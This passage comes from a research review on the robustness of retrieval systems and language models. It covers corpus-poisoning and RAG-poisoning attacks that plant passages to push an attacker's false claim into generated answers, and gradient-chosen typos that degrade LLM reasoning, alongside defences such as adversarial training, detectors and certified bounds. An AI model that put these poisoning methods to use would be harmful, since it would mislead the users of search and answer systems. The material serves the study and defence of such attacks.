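Li and colleagues tried a faster version of the attack on eight retrievers in 2026. They grouped similar training queries together, built one passage of 50 word pieces for each group with full access to the model, and added the passages to collections of millions. They then ran new queries and counted a success whenever at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20. With 50 planted passages, the attack succeeded on the following percentages of queries, averaged over five runs:

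| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Even ten planted passages were enough to reach the top 20 for 49% to 94% of Contriever's queries. This is partly because Contriever ranks passages by the inner product, which lets a passage score higher just by having a longer vector. Suppose the query is (0.8, 0.6), the right passage is (1, 0) and a planted passage is (0, 2). The planted passage scores 1.2 and the right one 0.8. Cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths, which would reduce the planted passage's score to 0.6 and leave the right one's at 0.8.

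Most retrievers built on large language models did much better, but Linq was an exception: the attack succeeded on 43.8% of HotpotQA queries against it. Size seems to help within the Qwen3 family, where the attack succeeded on 25.1% of HotpotQA queries against the smallest retriever and 11.0% against the largest.

It isn't clear why GTE resisted every attack, because its developers haven't published the details of its training. GTE interprets each word piece using the pieces on both sides of it, whereas Qwen3 uses only the earlier ones. Li and colleagues changed a small Qwen3 model to use both sides too, but it didn't become consistently more robust. The 0% success rate also comes from a single kind of attack, which may have failed only because the gradient was misleading, as attacks on some image defences did.

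The planted passages in this experiment were strings of word fragments in several languages. They could push useful results down, but hardly anyone would believe them. *TROPT* (2026) tested something closer to what a propagandist or scammer might want. It planted ten passages with malicious content in a collection of eight million, aiming to reach only people searching for Harry Potter. The attack succeeded on 72% to 76% of those queries with the two models tested, and a version with only API access to the model also worked. These rates aren't comparable with the ones in the table, because Li and colleagues' passages had to cover queries on every subject. Still, a retriever that looks safe in a broad test may be much easier to attack on a single topic.

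An attacker may not know what people will search for. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025) therefore started from an existing passage and looked for different words that give nearly the same vector. When they did this to the top result for each TREC 2019 query, the planted version reached the top ten for 43% of the queries and the top 50 for 79%. The figures for HotFlip were 68% and 77%, but the new method took about two minutes per passage, roughly a quarter of HotFlip's time.

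Many systems now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from the retrieved passages. An attacker can therefore also try to change the answer. In *Divide and Doubt* (2026), an attack succeeds only if the answer contains the attacker's false claim and leaves out the correct one. The attacker plants several passages that each support the false claim in a different way, because repeating it may not outweigh the genuine evidence that the system also retrieves.

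These systems often cut documents into chunks and re-rank the chunks before passing them to the language model. A planted passage that depends on its full length, or that reads like nonsense, may fail after these steps. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) therefore proposes planted text that is coherent and makes sense in short pieces, and tests it with chunks of 128 to 512 characters.

### Attacking a model without access to it

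Li and colleagues also took the passages they had built for one retriever and planted them in the collections that the other retrievers searched. The success rate was below 1% for every pair of models on all three datasets, even when the target was Contriever, which had failed on 89% to 99.5% of queries under direct attack.

Adversarial examples for image classifiers, by contrast, often transfer. One likely reason for the difference is that a planted passage has to rank in the top 20 of several million passages, while an altered image succeeds if the second classifier gives any wrong answer. The retrievers also differ more than the early digit classifiers did, which had all learned from the same small images. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in design, training and the arrangement of the vectors may all contribute.

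Li, Lupart and colleagues found that their passages transferred to some extent, and better than HotFlip's on most datasets. But their test was easier, because they built each passage to imitate one that already ranked first for the query and counted it as a success if it ranked above the lowest-ranked relevant passage.

A transfer rate below 1% is reassuring only if the attacker can't learn anything about the target. An attacker who can query the target may be able to train an imitation of it, as in PRADA, and craft passages against the imitation. Li and colleagues didn't test this, because training good imitations of several large retrievers would have taken too much computing, and poor ones would have made the targets look safer than they are. They warn that such an attack could come much closer to the results of an attack with full access. *SentAttack* (2026), a black-box attack that works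 on whole sentences, consistently beat earlier methods on MS MARCO, according to its developers.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training did little to protect the classifiers that Pruthi and colleagues attacked. When the attacker could only swap two letters, BERT's accuracy was 64.1% with ordinary training and 69.2% with adversarial training. Accuracy rose to 88.3% when they put a separate model in front of BERT to guess the intended words. When the attacker could use every kind of edit, this defence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 75%.

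The most accurate spelling corrector was not always the best defence. A corrector also helps by turning many misspellings into the same output, even a wrong one, because this leaves the attacker with fewer choices. In the earlier example, if the 70 edits led to only five different outputs, each with a 1% chance of fooling the classifier, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 51% to 5%.

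For re-rankers, adversarial training worked better, but it made ordinary results slightly worse. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of training a BERT re-ranker against synonym attacks:

| Training | MRR@10, no attack | MRR@10, under attack | Altered passages that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92% |
| Random synonyms | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63% |
| Adversarial | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55% |
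| Perturbation-invariant | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36% |

Training on random synonyms gave some protection, but training on worst-case synonyms gave more. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy got no such protection from random pixel noise. Adversarial training lowered scores on ordinary rankings by about 0.009 and raised them on attacked rankings by about 0.023. It would therefore raise a search service's average score only if attackers had altered the results for more than a quarter of its queries. A service might still use adversarial training if the attacks do serious harm.

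Perturbation-invariant training is Liu and colleagues' own method, and it avoids this cost. It combines two losses:

loss = λ · L₁ + (1 − λ) · L₂

L₁ is the ordinary ranking loss, and L₂ measures how much the ranking changes when altered versions replace some passages. The researchers set λ to 0.5. Like self-teaching for typos, the method uses the model's own output on the clean input as the target, so L₂ needs no relevance labels. In the version shown in the table, L₂ compares whole ranked lists.

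Over a third of the altered passages still rose in the ranking, and the researchers trained and tested the re-ranker on the same kind of attack. They acknowledge that they did not test other attacks and that producing the training examples takes a lot of time.

There is less evidence for dense retrievers. In a small trial, Li, Lupart and colleagues trained a retriever to treat 7,000 of their planted passages as irrelevant. This reduced the success rate of their attack by only 7.9% in relative terms, without hurting ordinary performance.

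### Detecting altered text

A search service can also try to remove suspicious documents before ranking. Chen and colleagues built a collection of about 164,000 passages altered by PRADA, PAT and IDEM, and trained classifiers to tell them from the originals. A classifier trained on all three attacks was right 98% of the time. One trained only on PRADA was right 99.8% of the time on PRADA's passages, but it labelled nearly all the passages altered by the other two attacks as genuine, so its accuracy on those attacks was about 50%, no better than chance.

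Detection can also do more harm than the attack. Chen and colleagues allowed up to three altered passages among each query's 1,000 candidates, which reduced a re-ranker's MRR@10 from 0.392 to 0.360. They then removed the passages that each detector flagged:

| Detector | MRR@10 after removal |
|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the passage | 0.384 |
| Classifier that reads the passage and the query | 0.345 |
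| Grammar check | 0.304 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.273 |

A perplexity filter removes text that a language model finds improbable. Only the first detector improved on having no defence. The others removed too many relevant passages, with the perplexity filter removing an average of 0.31 relevant passages per query. A classifier given the query as well as the passage was more accurate overall but less useful. Attackers try to make passages look relevant, so the classifier learned to treat relevance as a sign of an attack. Even the best detector wrongly flagged 1.6% of the original passages, so with 1,000 candidates it would remove about 16 of them to catch at most three altered ones.

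Perplexity filters are also becoming easier to evade. On the TREC 2019 queries, HotFlip's passages had an average perplexity of 6,033, while those of Li, Lupart and colleagues averaged 189. On a dataset of Quora questions, a filter could hardly distinguish the newer passages from ordinary ones.

Newer defences try to stop planted passages without having to recognise each attack by its wording. *ProGRank* (2026) lists approaches including splitting or masking passages during retrieval, re-ranking them, having a language model check them, and tracing a bad answer back to the text that caused it. It also cites benchmarks in which attackers who adapted to a defence weakened many of these methods, so a fair test has to let the attacker adapt. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), for example, includes an attacker who scatters the harmful words throughout a document, which should make it harder for a defence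 to remove them all at once.

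## How do typos change the answers of language models?

Many people no longer read the passages that a search returns, because a language model reads them and writes an answer. A typo can spoil this answer by causing the search to return the wrong passages or the model to misread the question or the passages. Evidence of reading errors goes back to machine translation, which has no search step.

### Early evidence from translation

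In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) added spelling errors to texts and had neural systems translate them into English. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. The table shows the results for two systems translating from German: Nematus, which reads word pieces, and charCNN, which builds a vector for each word from its characters.

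| Change to the German text | charCNN | Nematus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 34.2 |
| Swap two letters in every word of four or more letters | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| Replace one letter in every word with a neighbouring key | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| Insert errors that people have made | 14.0 | 10.7 |

The drops are so large partly because the programs altered nearly every word. The human errors came from Wikipedia revisions and texts by language learners, and the researchers had examples for only about 40% of the words in the test text. So human errors may look milder in the table only because there were fewer of them.

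Google Translate had the same problem. Human errors reduced its score on German from 38.7 to 18.6, and accepting the first suggestion of Google's spell checker raised it only to 25.0. For Czech, the spell checker made the translations slightly worse.

Training on one kind of error gave little protection against another. Training a simple French system on keyboard typos raised its score on texts with such typos from 4.3 to 29.8, but its score on human errors rose only from 12.6 to 13.2. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), however, found that training on a mixture of artificial errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the score that another system had lost to human errors, although it made no significant difference on a second test, MTNT.

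### Telling search errors from reading errors

A system that searches before it answers typically uses the question twice, once for the search and once in the prompt for the language model. An experimenter can therefore misspell one copy and leave the other correct. Suppose such a test gave the following results (the figures are invented):

| Question used for the search | Question shown to the model | Correct answers |
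|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 70% |
| Misspelled | Correct | 56% |
| Correct | Misspelled | 66% |
| Misspelled | Misspelled | 53% |

Here, misspelling only the search lowers the score by 14 points, and misspelling only the prompt lowers it by 4. Misspelling both lowers it by 17 points, one less than the sum, which could happen if a few questions fail with either misspelling alone.

A stricter version of the test skips the search and supplies passages that people have confirmed contain the answer, so any remaining loss of accuracy must come from how the model processes the question and passages. Asking the questions without any passages also helps, because a model can answer some questions correctly from its training even when the search fails.

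Search errors limit how many questions a language model can answer, even if it reads the retrieved passages perfectly. In Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas's tests on Natural Questions, the first five passages contained an answer for only half of the questions with typos, so a model that relied on those passages alone could answer at most half of them.

*QE-RAG* (2025) is a benchmark for search-supported question answering, with three kinds of error in the questions: neighbouring-key typos, substituted characters that look alike, and ordinary misspellings. Existing systems handled these errors poorly, including systems that reformulate the query or search several times. Retrieving the correct documents for a misspelled question made the answers more robust, so search errors seem to cause some of the wrong answers, though reading errors may also contribute.

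*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) makes five altered versions of each question by misspelling 10% or 25% of its words. One example, "when does the cannes film festival take plac", leaves the festival's name intact, so an average over many such typos is weak evidence of how misspelled names affect answers.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on reading errors. It tested language models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that come with the passage needed to answer them. The models don't have to search for the passage, so finding the wrong one can't explain the losses in accuracy. The study also used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In each test, 10% of the words were given typos, either by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or by swapping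 two adjacent characters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | BoolQ, no typos | BoolQ, wrong keys | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, no typos | GSM8K, wrong keys | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 87.5 | 80.9 | 82.6 | 80.4 | 72.9 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 83.4 | 72.3 | 75.2 | 69.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 (2024) | 84.7 | 73.1 | 75.8 | 39.7 | 27.6 | 20.1 |
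| Qwen3.5 9B (2026) | 87.8 | 80.3 | 81.2 | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 |

Reading errors lowered these models' BoolQ scores by 5 to 12 points. The drop would probably be smaller in a search system with well-edited passages, since a person who mistypes one word of a short question adds far fewer errors than this test did. Extra words such as "um" and "you know" changed the scores by less than one point, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the drop.

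### When a typo changes the problem

The losses on the maths problems were larger, but not all of them are reading errors. If a typo turns "12 eggs" into "21 eggs", a model that calculates with 21 has correctly solved the problem as written, and nobody could recover the original number without more information.

Typos in numbers account for much of the damage. Among problems that the models had solved without typos, Zhu and colleagues found that swaps led to a wrong answer 77% of the time if they were in a number and 33% of the time if they weren't. Swapping two different digits usually gives another plausible number, whereas a wrong key may put a letter in the number. This may be why swaps did more harm than wrong keys on GSM8K but less on BoolQ, for all four models.

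A further test used maths problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Typos in the relevant part reduced accuracy by 21 points, while typos in an irrelevant part of the same length reduced it by 2.5 points, a drop that was not statistically significant. As in retrieval, the effect of a typo depends heavily on its position.

The other 33% is still unexplained. A misspelled word breaks into unusual fragments, and Zhu and colleagues found that these attract a disproportionate share of the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word piece influences the others. They then ran misspelled problems while restoring parts of the model's processing from the correctly spelled versions. Restoring the attention alone made Llama 3.1 worse. Restoring the input embeddings alone recovered 56% of its loss, and restoring both recovered 71%. Restoring both also recovered about half of the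 loss for Mistral and Gemma, but Qwen showed no clear recovery. Each test used only 100 problems, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that correcting the attention helps little when the model is still reading the misspelled word.

### Chosen typos and random ones

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, searched for especially harmful typos as follows:

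1. Use the gradient to find the words that most affect the model's output.
2. Make a batch of altered questions, each with a typo in one of these words. The typo can be a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space.
3. Keep the version that makes the model most likely to reply that it can't answer.
4. Repeat for each further typo.

The table covers models from 2023 and early 2024. It gives the average percentage of correct answers over three sets of questions: GSM8K, BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions).

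| Model | No typos | Four random typos | Four chosen typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 50.1 | 47.5 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 45.3 | 45.0 | 37.0 |
| Vicuna 33B | 49.8 | 49.2 | 40.1 |

The random typos barely changed the scores, while the chosen ones lowered them by 8 to 12 points. Gan and colleagues chose the typos for Vicuna by attacking Mistral, so the attack works without access to the target model. Eight typos taken from attacks on other models also reduced the GSM8K score of gpt-3.5-turbo, the 2023 model behind ChatGPT, from 72% to 58%.

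The two studies differ on how much random typos matter. In Gan and colleagues' test, four typos per problem reduced Mistral's GSM8K score by 4.5 points. In Zhu and colleagues' test, typos in 10% of the words, or about four or five words per problem, reduced the score of a slightly newer Mistral by 12 to 20 points. The tests used different prompts and different kinds of typo. Gan and colleagues included extra spaces and never doubled a digit.

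Even within Zhu and colleagues' paper, the loss in accuracy varies widely. Wrong keys in 10% of the words lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy on GSM8K by 18 points in the main test, 5 points in another experiment and 38 points in a third. The experiments used different samples of problems and different prompts. Accuracy fell in all three, but by amounts too different to summarize in a single figure.

### Models released in 2026

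Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, with its built-in reasoning switched off and with it set to high. The scores are averages over BoolQ, GSM8K and two tests of everyday knowledge and inference:

| GPT-5.4 setting | No typos | Wrong keys | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| Reasoning high | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

GPT-5.4 was more accurate than the small models, but typos still lowered its accuracy by 5 to 15 points. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse, perhaps because an early misreading carries through more steps. The evidence for this is fairly weak. They used only 100 questions per task, so chance can easily move a score on one task by three or four points. On one of the four tasks, wrong-key typos did less harm with reasoning than without it. In the same tests, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 42%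 of the maths problems without typos and 50% with wrong-key typos when it had to answer directly, an increase that was probably due to chance.

A search in October 2026 found no published typo tests of flagship models newer than GPT-5.4.

Correcting the text first did not reliably help. When Llama 3.1 corrected its own input, it recovered half of the accuracy it had lost to wrong-key typos on GSM8K, but its BoolQ accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Random guessing would score about 50%, so many of the responses probably contained no usable yes or no. A spell checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to wrong-key typos on BoolQ and 13% on GSM8K, but it made results worse on both when the typos were swapped letters.

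Most of these experiments use English. Zhu and colleagues also ran a Chinese maths test, in which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 (2024) fell from 94% to 64%. But they replaced characters with their neighbours in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, and people who type Chinese by pronunciation don't make that mistake. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) studies mistakes people make when typing Japanese. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) covers other languages, and *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) combines typos with second-language English.

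### Medical advice

A maths problem has one right answer, but medical advice can change without becoming worse. It can also change when the question stays the same, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A study of typos in medical messages therefore has to separate the effect of the typos from this random variation, then check whether the new advice is worse.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, did both. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The messages came from 61 invented cancer cases and 147 health questions on Reddit. The researchers altered each message in nine ways, none of which should affect the treatment:

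- They added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put the whole text in lower case or capitals.
- They made the tone uncertain ("maybe", "I think") or colourful ("oh god", "really").
- They swapped the patient's gender or removed it.

The typos affected 3% of the characters, or about one typo for every six words. Each model answered every version three times. Another program, which used the smaller Llama 3, then recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

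To allow for random variation, the researchers also compared repeated answers to the unaltered messages. If the advice differs in 15% of these repeats and in 22% of the answers to messages with typos, the typos account for 7 percentage points. The table shows such differences for advice on managing at home. The last column is based on clinicians' answers, which the researchers had for 60% to 80% of the cases.

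| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Typos changed the advice about as often as extra spaces did, but they led to fewer harmful changes. The 1.0 in the table is not statistically significant, but the 1.8 is. A colourful tone was the most harmful. Models wrongly told more patients to stay at home, but overall accuracy stayed about the same, so other mistakes, such as unnecessary visits, presumably became rarer. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would miss this change in the kinds of mistakes.

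The researchers repeated the test with the models' randomness switched off, but the results are hard to interpret because the text and table in their appendix differ. According to the text, the alterations changed 24% of recommendations on average, compared with an assumed 0% for unaltered messages. The table lists 24% for unaltered messages and 24.8% for those with typos. The effect of typos in this check could therefore be large or close to zero.

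Women fared worse than men in several respects. After most of the alterations, the models were more likely to change their advice on whether to see a clinician for women than for men, and more likely to wrongly tell women not to see one. The models changed their advice on managing at home more often for men, but more often wrongly told women to stay at home. With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

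Gourabathina and colleagues chose typos and extra spaces partly to imitate messages from patients who have limited English or are less used to computers. A program made these errors at random, so the study doesn't measure how such patients would fare with their own messages.

In a separate test with 1,333 clinical cases, the models had to name the disease, in some versions after a conversation with a simulated patient. Typos reduced accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points. Every other alteration, even putting the text in lower case, reduced it by 5 to 9 points, so misspelling doesn't seem to have been especially harmful here.

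Doctors may also react to how a patient writes, but this study didn't test them on the altered messages. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how clinicians and language models choose treatments when the patient's gender or the style or format of the case changes.

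## Can good results be expected for queries unlike those in training?

A benchmark scores a retriever on each of its test queries and averages the results. If the queries are a random sample from one source, such as a search engine's log, the average estimates how well the retriever would do on further queries from that source. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Generative Information Retrieval Models*, write it as an expected value:

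E[ M(π(q, D, f), y) ], for queries q drawn from G

Here π is the ranking that retriever f produces for query q over the collection D, y stands for the relevance labels, and M is a measure such as nDCG@10. The training and test queries both come from G, and the formula does not cover queries from any other source.

A retriever can fail completely on one kind of query with little effect on its average score, even if that average is measured precisely. Suppose 2% of the test queries ask how to do something, and a retriever scores 0 on these and 0.40 on everything else. Its average is 0.392, barely below 0.40. In a service where 30% of queries ask how to do something, its average would be 0.28.

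In their 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues recommend also checking how much scores vary between queries, as measured by the variance. But a retriever that scores 1 on 99% of queries and 0 on the rest has a variance of only about 0.01, so a low variance doesn't rule out complete failure on some queries either.

Anyone who expects good results on other queries therefore needs a further reason, such as a good record on many unrelated collections, a check of every possible misspelling, a mathematical proof, or a system that can detect its own failures.

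### Results on unfamiliar collections

In 2021, dense retrievers had a poor record outside their training data. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested ten retrieval systems on 18 English datasets, ranging from tweets to biomedical papers. Most had been trained on MS MARCO and were not trained further. On MS MARCO, the dense retriever TAS-B had an nDCG@10 of 0.408, compared with 0.228 for BM25. On the 18 other datasets, TAS-B scored 2.8% lower than BM25 on average, and it scored lower on 10 of them. A re-ranker applied to BM25's results scored 11% higher than BM25 alone, but it took 450 milliseconds per query, compared with 14 for TAS-B.

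MS MARCO scores were also a poor predictor of which dense retriever would do better on other collections. TAS-B was slightly ahead of ANCE on MS MARCO, but on a collection of COVID-19 papers, ANCE scored 0.654 and TAS-B 0.481. The documents TAS-B returned there had a median length of 10 words, compared with 160 for ANCE.

Some of BM25's advantage came from the way researchers had labelled the datasets. They often used keyword search to choose which documents to judge, and the scoring counts unjudged documents as irrelevant. For the COVID-19 queries, nobody had judged 32% of TAS-B's top ten results, compared with 6% of BM25's. After Thakur and colleagues judged the unjudged documents, ANCE's score rose from 0.654 to 0.735, while BM25's rose only from 0.656 to 0.668.

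Dense retrievers have improved a lot since then. Li and colleagues tested nine retrievers on 30 datasets from four benchmarks. BRIGHT has long questions that require reasoning and cover subjects such as biology, programming and mathematics, and BrowseComp-Plus has difficult questions about long web pages. The table shows the average nDCG@10 for six of the retrievers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Retriever | MS MARCO (3 datasets) | BEIR (13) | BRIGHT (12) | BrowseComp-Plus (2) |
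|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.2 | 42.0 | 14.5 | 4.1 |
| Contriever | 58.3 | 47.3 | 15.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 22.7 | 19.4 |
| Linq | 64.2 | 62.2 | 24.2 | 11.6 |
| GTE | 64.4 | 62.8 | 23.3 | 17.6 |
| ReasonEmbed | 55.2 | 48.3 | 37.9 | 16.5 |

The three general-purpose retrievers, Qwen3, Linq and GTE, each beat BM25 on at least 26 of the 30 datasets, but the exceptions were hard to predict. On Touché-2020, a collection of arguments about controversial questions, BM25 scored 44.4 and the best of the three scored 35.7. On questions about Pony, a little-used programming language, Linq scored 23.7, BM25 7.9, GTE 2.5 and Qwen3 1.0. The three retrievers scored nearly the same on the MS MARCO development queries, so those scores did not predict their difference on Pony.

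High BEIR scores are also weaker evidence of transfer than they were in 2021. Seven of the original 18 datasets come with training data, so developers may since have trained their retrievers on some of them. Outsiders can't check whether GTE was trained on them, because its training details are unpublished.

### An estimate of almost zero

Li and colleagues also used a classifier to sort the queries into eight types, such as questions of fact, requests for instructions and plain keywords. Since some datasets are much easier than others, they fitted a statistical model that splits each score into parts:

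score = effect of the retriever and query type + ease of the dataset + ease of the query + error

They used this to estimate how each retriever would score on each type of query in a dataset of average difficulty. The three general-purpose retrievers led on all eight types. ReasonEmbed's estimated scores were 0.2 on requests for instructions and 0.8 on requests for advice, compared with 26.2 and 29.9 for BM25.

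ReasonEmbed's near-zero estimates, which the researchers call a near-complete failure, make its performance look worse than it was. Its actual score was at least 12.9 on every dataset, and the estimates are lower because they are adjusted for difficulty. If retrievers typically score 45 points higher on an easy dataset than on an average one, a retriever that scores 48 on the easy one gets an adjusted estimate of 3.

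Quora is probably the dataset responsible. It supplies 10,000 of the roughly 43,000 queries in the study, and the task is to find an earlier question with the same meaning. ReasonEmbed scored 48.5 on it, BM25 scored 76.9, and the other seven retrievers scored between 81 and 90. The 28-point gap between ReasonEmbed and BM25 on Quora is close to the 26-point difference in the estimates for instruction queries.

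The estimates by type of collection support this explanation. On text from online communities, ReasonEmbed's estimate was 4.5 and BM25's was 26.6, even though ReasonEmbed had the higher actual score on eight of the group's nine datasets. The exception was Quora, which has 88% of the group's queries. ReasonEmbed therefore seems to be bad at finding duplicate questions, and it may not be especially bad at requests for instructions. This is still a serious weakness that its excellent results on BRIGHT would not have revealed.

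### Retrievers that write the document's name

In generative retrieval, a language model reads the query and writes the identifier of a document, such as the title of a Wikipedia page, instead of using a vector search. The model therefore has to store its knowledge of the collection in its weights. Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two such models, BART and CorpusBrain, with BM25 and the dense retriever DPR. They trained each neural model on one set of questions and tested it on another. The scores are R-precision, the percentage of the top R results that are relevant for a query with R relevant pages.

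| System | NQ, trained on NQ | NQ, trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA, trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA, trained on NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (no training) | 25.8 | 25.8 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| DPR | 53.9 | 41.2 | 26.1 | 23.1 |
| BART | 48.9 | 18.8 | 41.6 | 36.4 |
| CorpusBrain | 57.6 | 33.4 | 50.7 | 47.0 |

When trained on HotpotQA instead of Natural Questions (NQ), the two generative models scored 42% to 62% lower on NQ, and BART fell below BM25. DPR scored 24% lower. When trained on NQ instead of HotpotQA, all three models scored only 7% to 13% lower on HotpotQA.

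Changing the task could matter even more. CorpusBrain scored 90.7 on entity linking (deciding which page a name refers to) when it was trained on that task, but less than 10 when it was trained on any of the four other tasks instead. Yet a version trained on question answering scored 79.2 on fact checking, close to the 81.4 of a version trained on fact checking itself. Good results on one new task are therefore weak evidence that results will be good on another.

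The generative models handled typos no better than DPR. On fact-checking claims, they lost 68% to 74% of their score, compared with 54% for DPR. On NQ, all three neural models lost about half.

A search service also keeps adding documents, which could be a particular problem for a model that stores the collection in its weights. CorpusBrain, one such model, scored 31% lower on questions involving pages added after training than on questions about the original pages. But BM25, which needs no training, scored 30% lower, so the questions involving new pages may have been harder, although DPR scored only 10% lower on them.

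### Are size and messy training data enough?

Some people might argue that very large retrievers make this question less important. Their training data covers a large part of the web, including most common misspellings and most ways of asking a question, so few queries are really unlike it. The general-purpose retrievers' results fit this view. They lose little from typos, they lead on every type of query that Li and colleagues distinguished, and within the Qwen3 family the larger models usually tolerate altered queries better.

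The same study also found good evidence against relying on model size. ReasonEmbed has eight billion parameters, yet it did far worse on Quora than Contriever, which has 110 million. On MS MARCO, synonyms hurt the large retrievers about as much as the small ones. The Qwen3 retriever that did well on average was almost useless for questions about Pony.

Li and colleagues conclude that neither a retriever's size nor its general design reliably predicts how robust it will be, and they advise choosing a retriever by how well it performs under the conditions where people will use it. Size and varied training data seem to make good results more likely on common kinds of query. They give much less reason for confidence about rare names or specialised subjects, because developers usually can't say exactly what a huge training set lacks.

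### Trying every misspelling

For some queries, a tester can try every small misspelling instead of a random sample. A query of 30 letters, ignoring spaces, allows the following single edits:

| Edit | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| Delete a letter | 30 |
| Replace a letter | 30 × 25 = 750 |
| Insert a letter | 31 × 26 = 806 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 29 |
| Total | 1,615 |

The number of different misspellings is slightly smaller, because some edits give the same result, such as inserting an "e" before or after another "e". Two edits give about 1,615² / 2, or 1.3 million, combinations, and three give about 700 million.

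Thakur and colleagues found that TAS-B takes 14 milliseconds per query to search a million documents on a graphics processor. At that speed, running all the single edits of one query would take about 23 seconds, the double edits five hours and the triple edits nearly four months. Running the single edits of all 6,980 MS MARCO development queries would take just under two days. Batching queries would be faster, but each further edit would still multiply the work by several hundred.

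Testing every one-letter edit of a query can show that none of them, accidental or deliberate, pushes the right passage out of the top ten. The result applies only to that query and the current collection, because a passage added later could displace the right one.

The tester also has to know the query in advance, so the method can't cover a question that nobody has asked before. It is practical for a medicines register, where most searches are for names on a fixed list, or for a search engine's most popular queries.

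### Proving that no change can succeed

Trying every version of a whole document is impossible. If each of 20 words has five synonyms, there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, versions. A certified defence instead calculates a limit that holds for all of them.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, credit Jia and colleagues (2019) with some of the first such guarantees for text. Jia and colleagues worked on models that classify texts, and used interval bound propagation:

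1. For each word, look up the vectors of all its allowed replacements and note the lowest and highest value of each number.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest output that each unit in the network's first layer could have. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1.
3. Use these ranges as the input to the next layer, and continue to the end of the network.
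4. If the lowest possible score of the right class is higher than the highest possible score of any other class, no combination of replacements can change the answer.

The ranges tend to become too wide, because they include combinations of values that no actual text would produce. The method can therefore fail to certify a safe text. Wu and colleagues add that it doesn't work for models that take word pieces as input, such as BERT.

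Randomized smoothing averages a model's output over many randomly altered copies of the input. Researchers have applied it to rankings to guarantee that no document outside the top K results can enter the top K, even if an attacker replaces every word in the document with a synonym from a fixed list.

To get a document's smoothed score, the system makes random copies of the document, choosing each word from a short list of similar words, and averages the re-ranker's scores, which run from 0 to 1. When an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the new word has its own list, which partly overlaps with the old one. The more the lists overlap, the less the average can change. If o₁, o₂ and so on are the smallest possible overlaps for the words in the document, the attacker can raise its smoothed score by at most

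1 − o₁ · o₂ · o₃ · …

The guarantee holds if the gap between the scores at ranks K and K + 1 is larger than this limit for every lower-ranked document.

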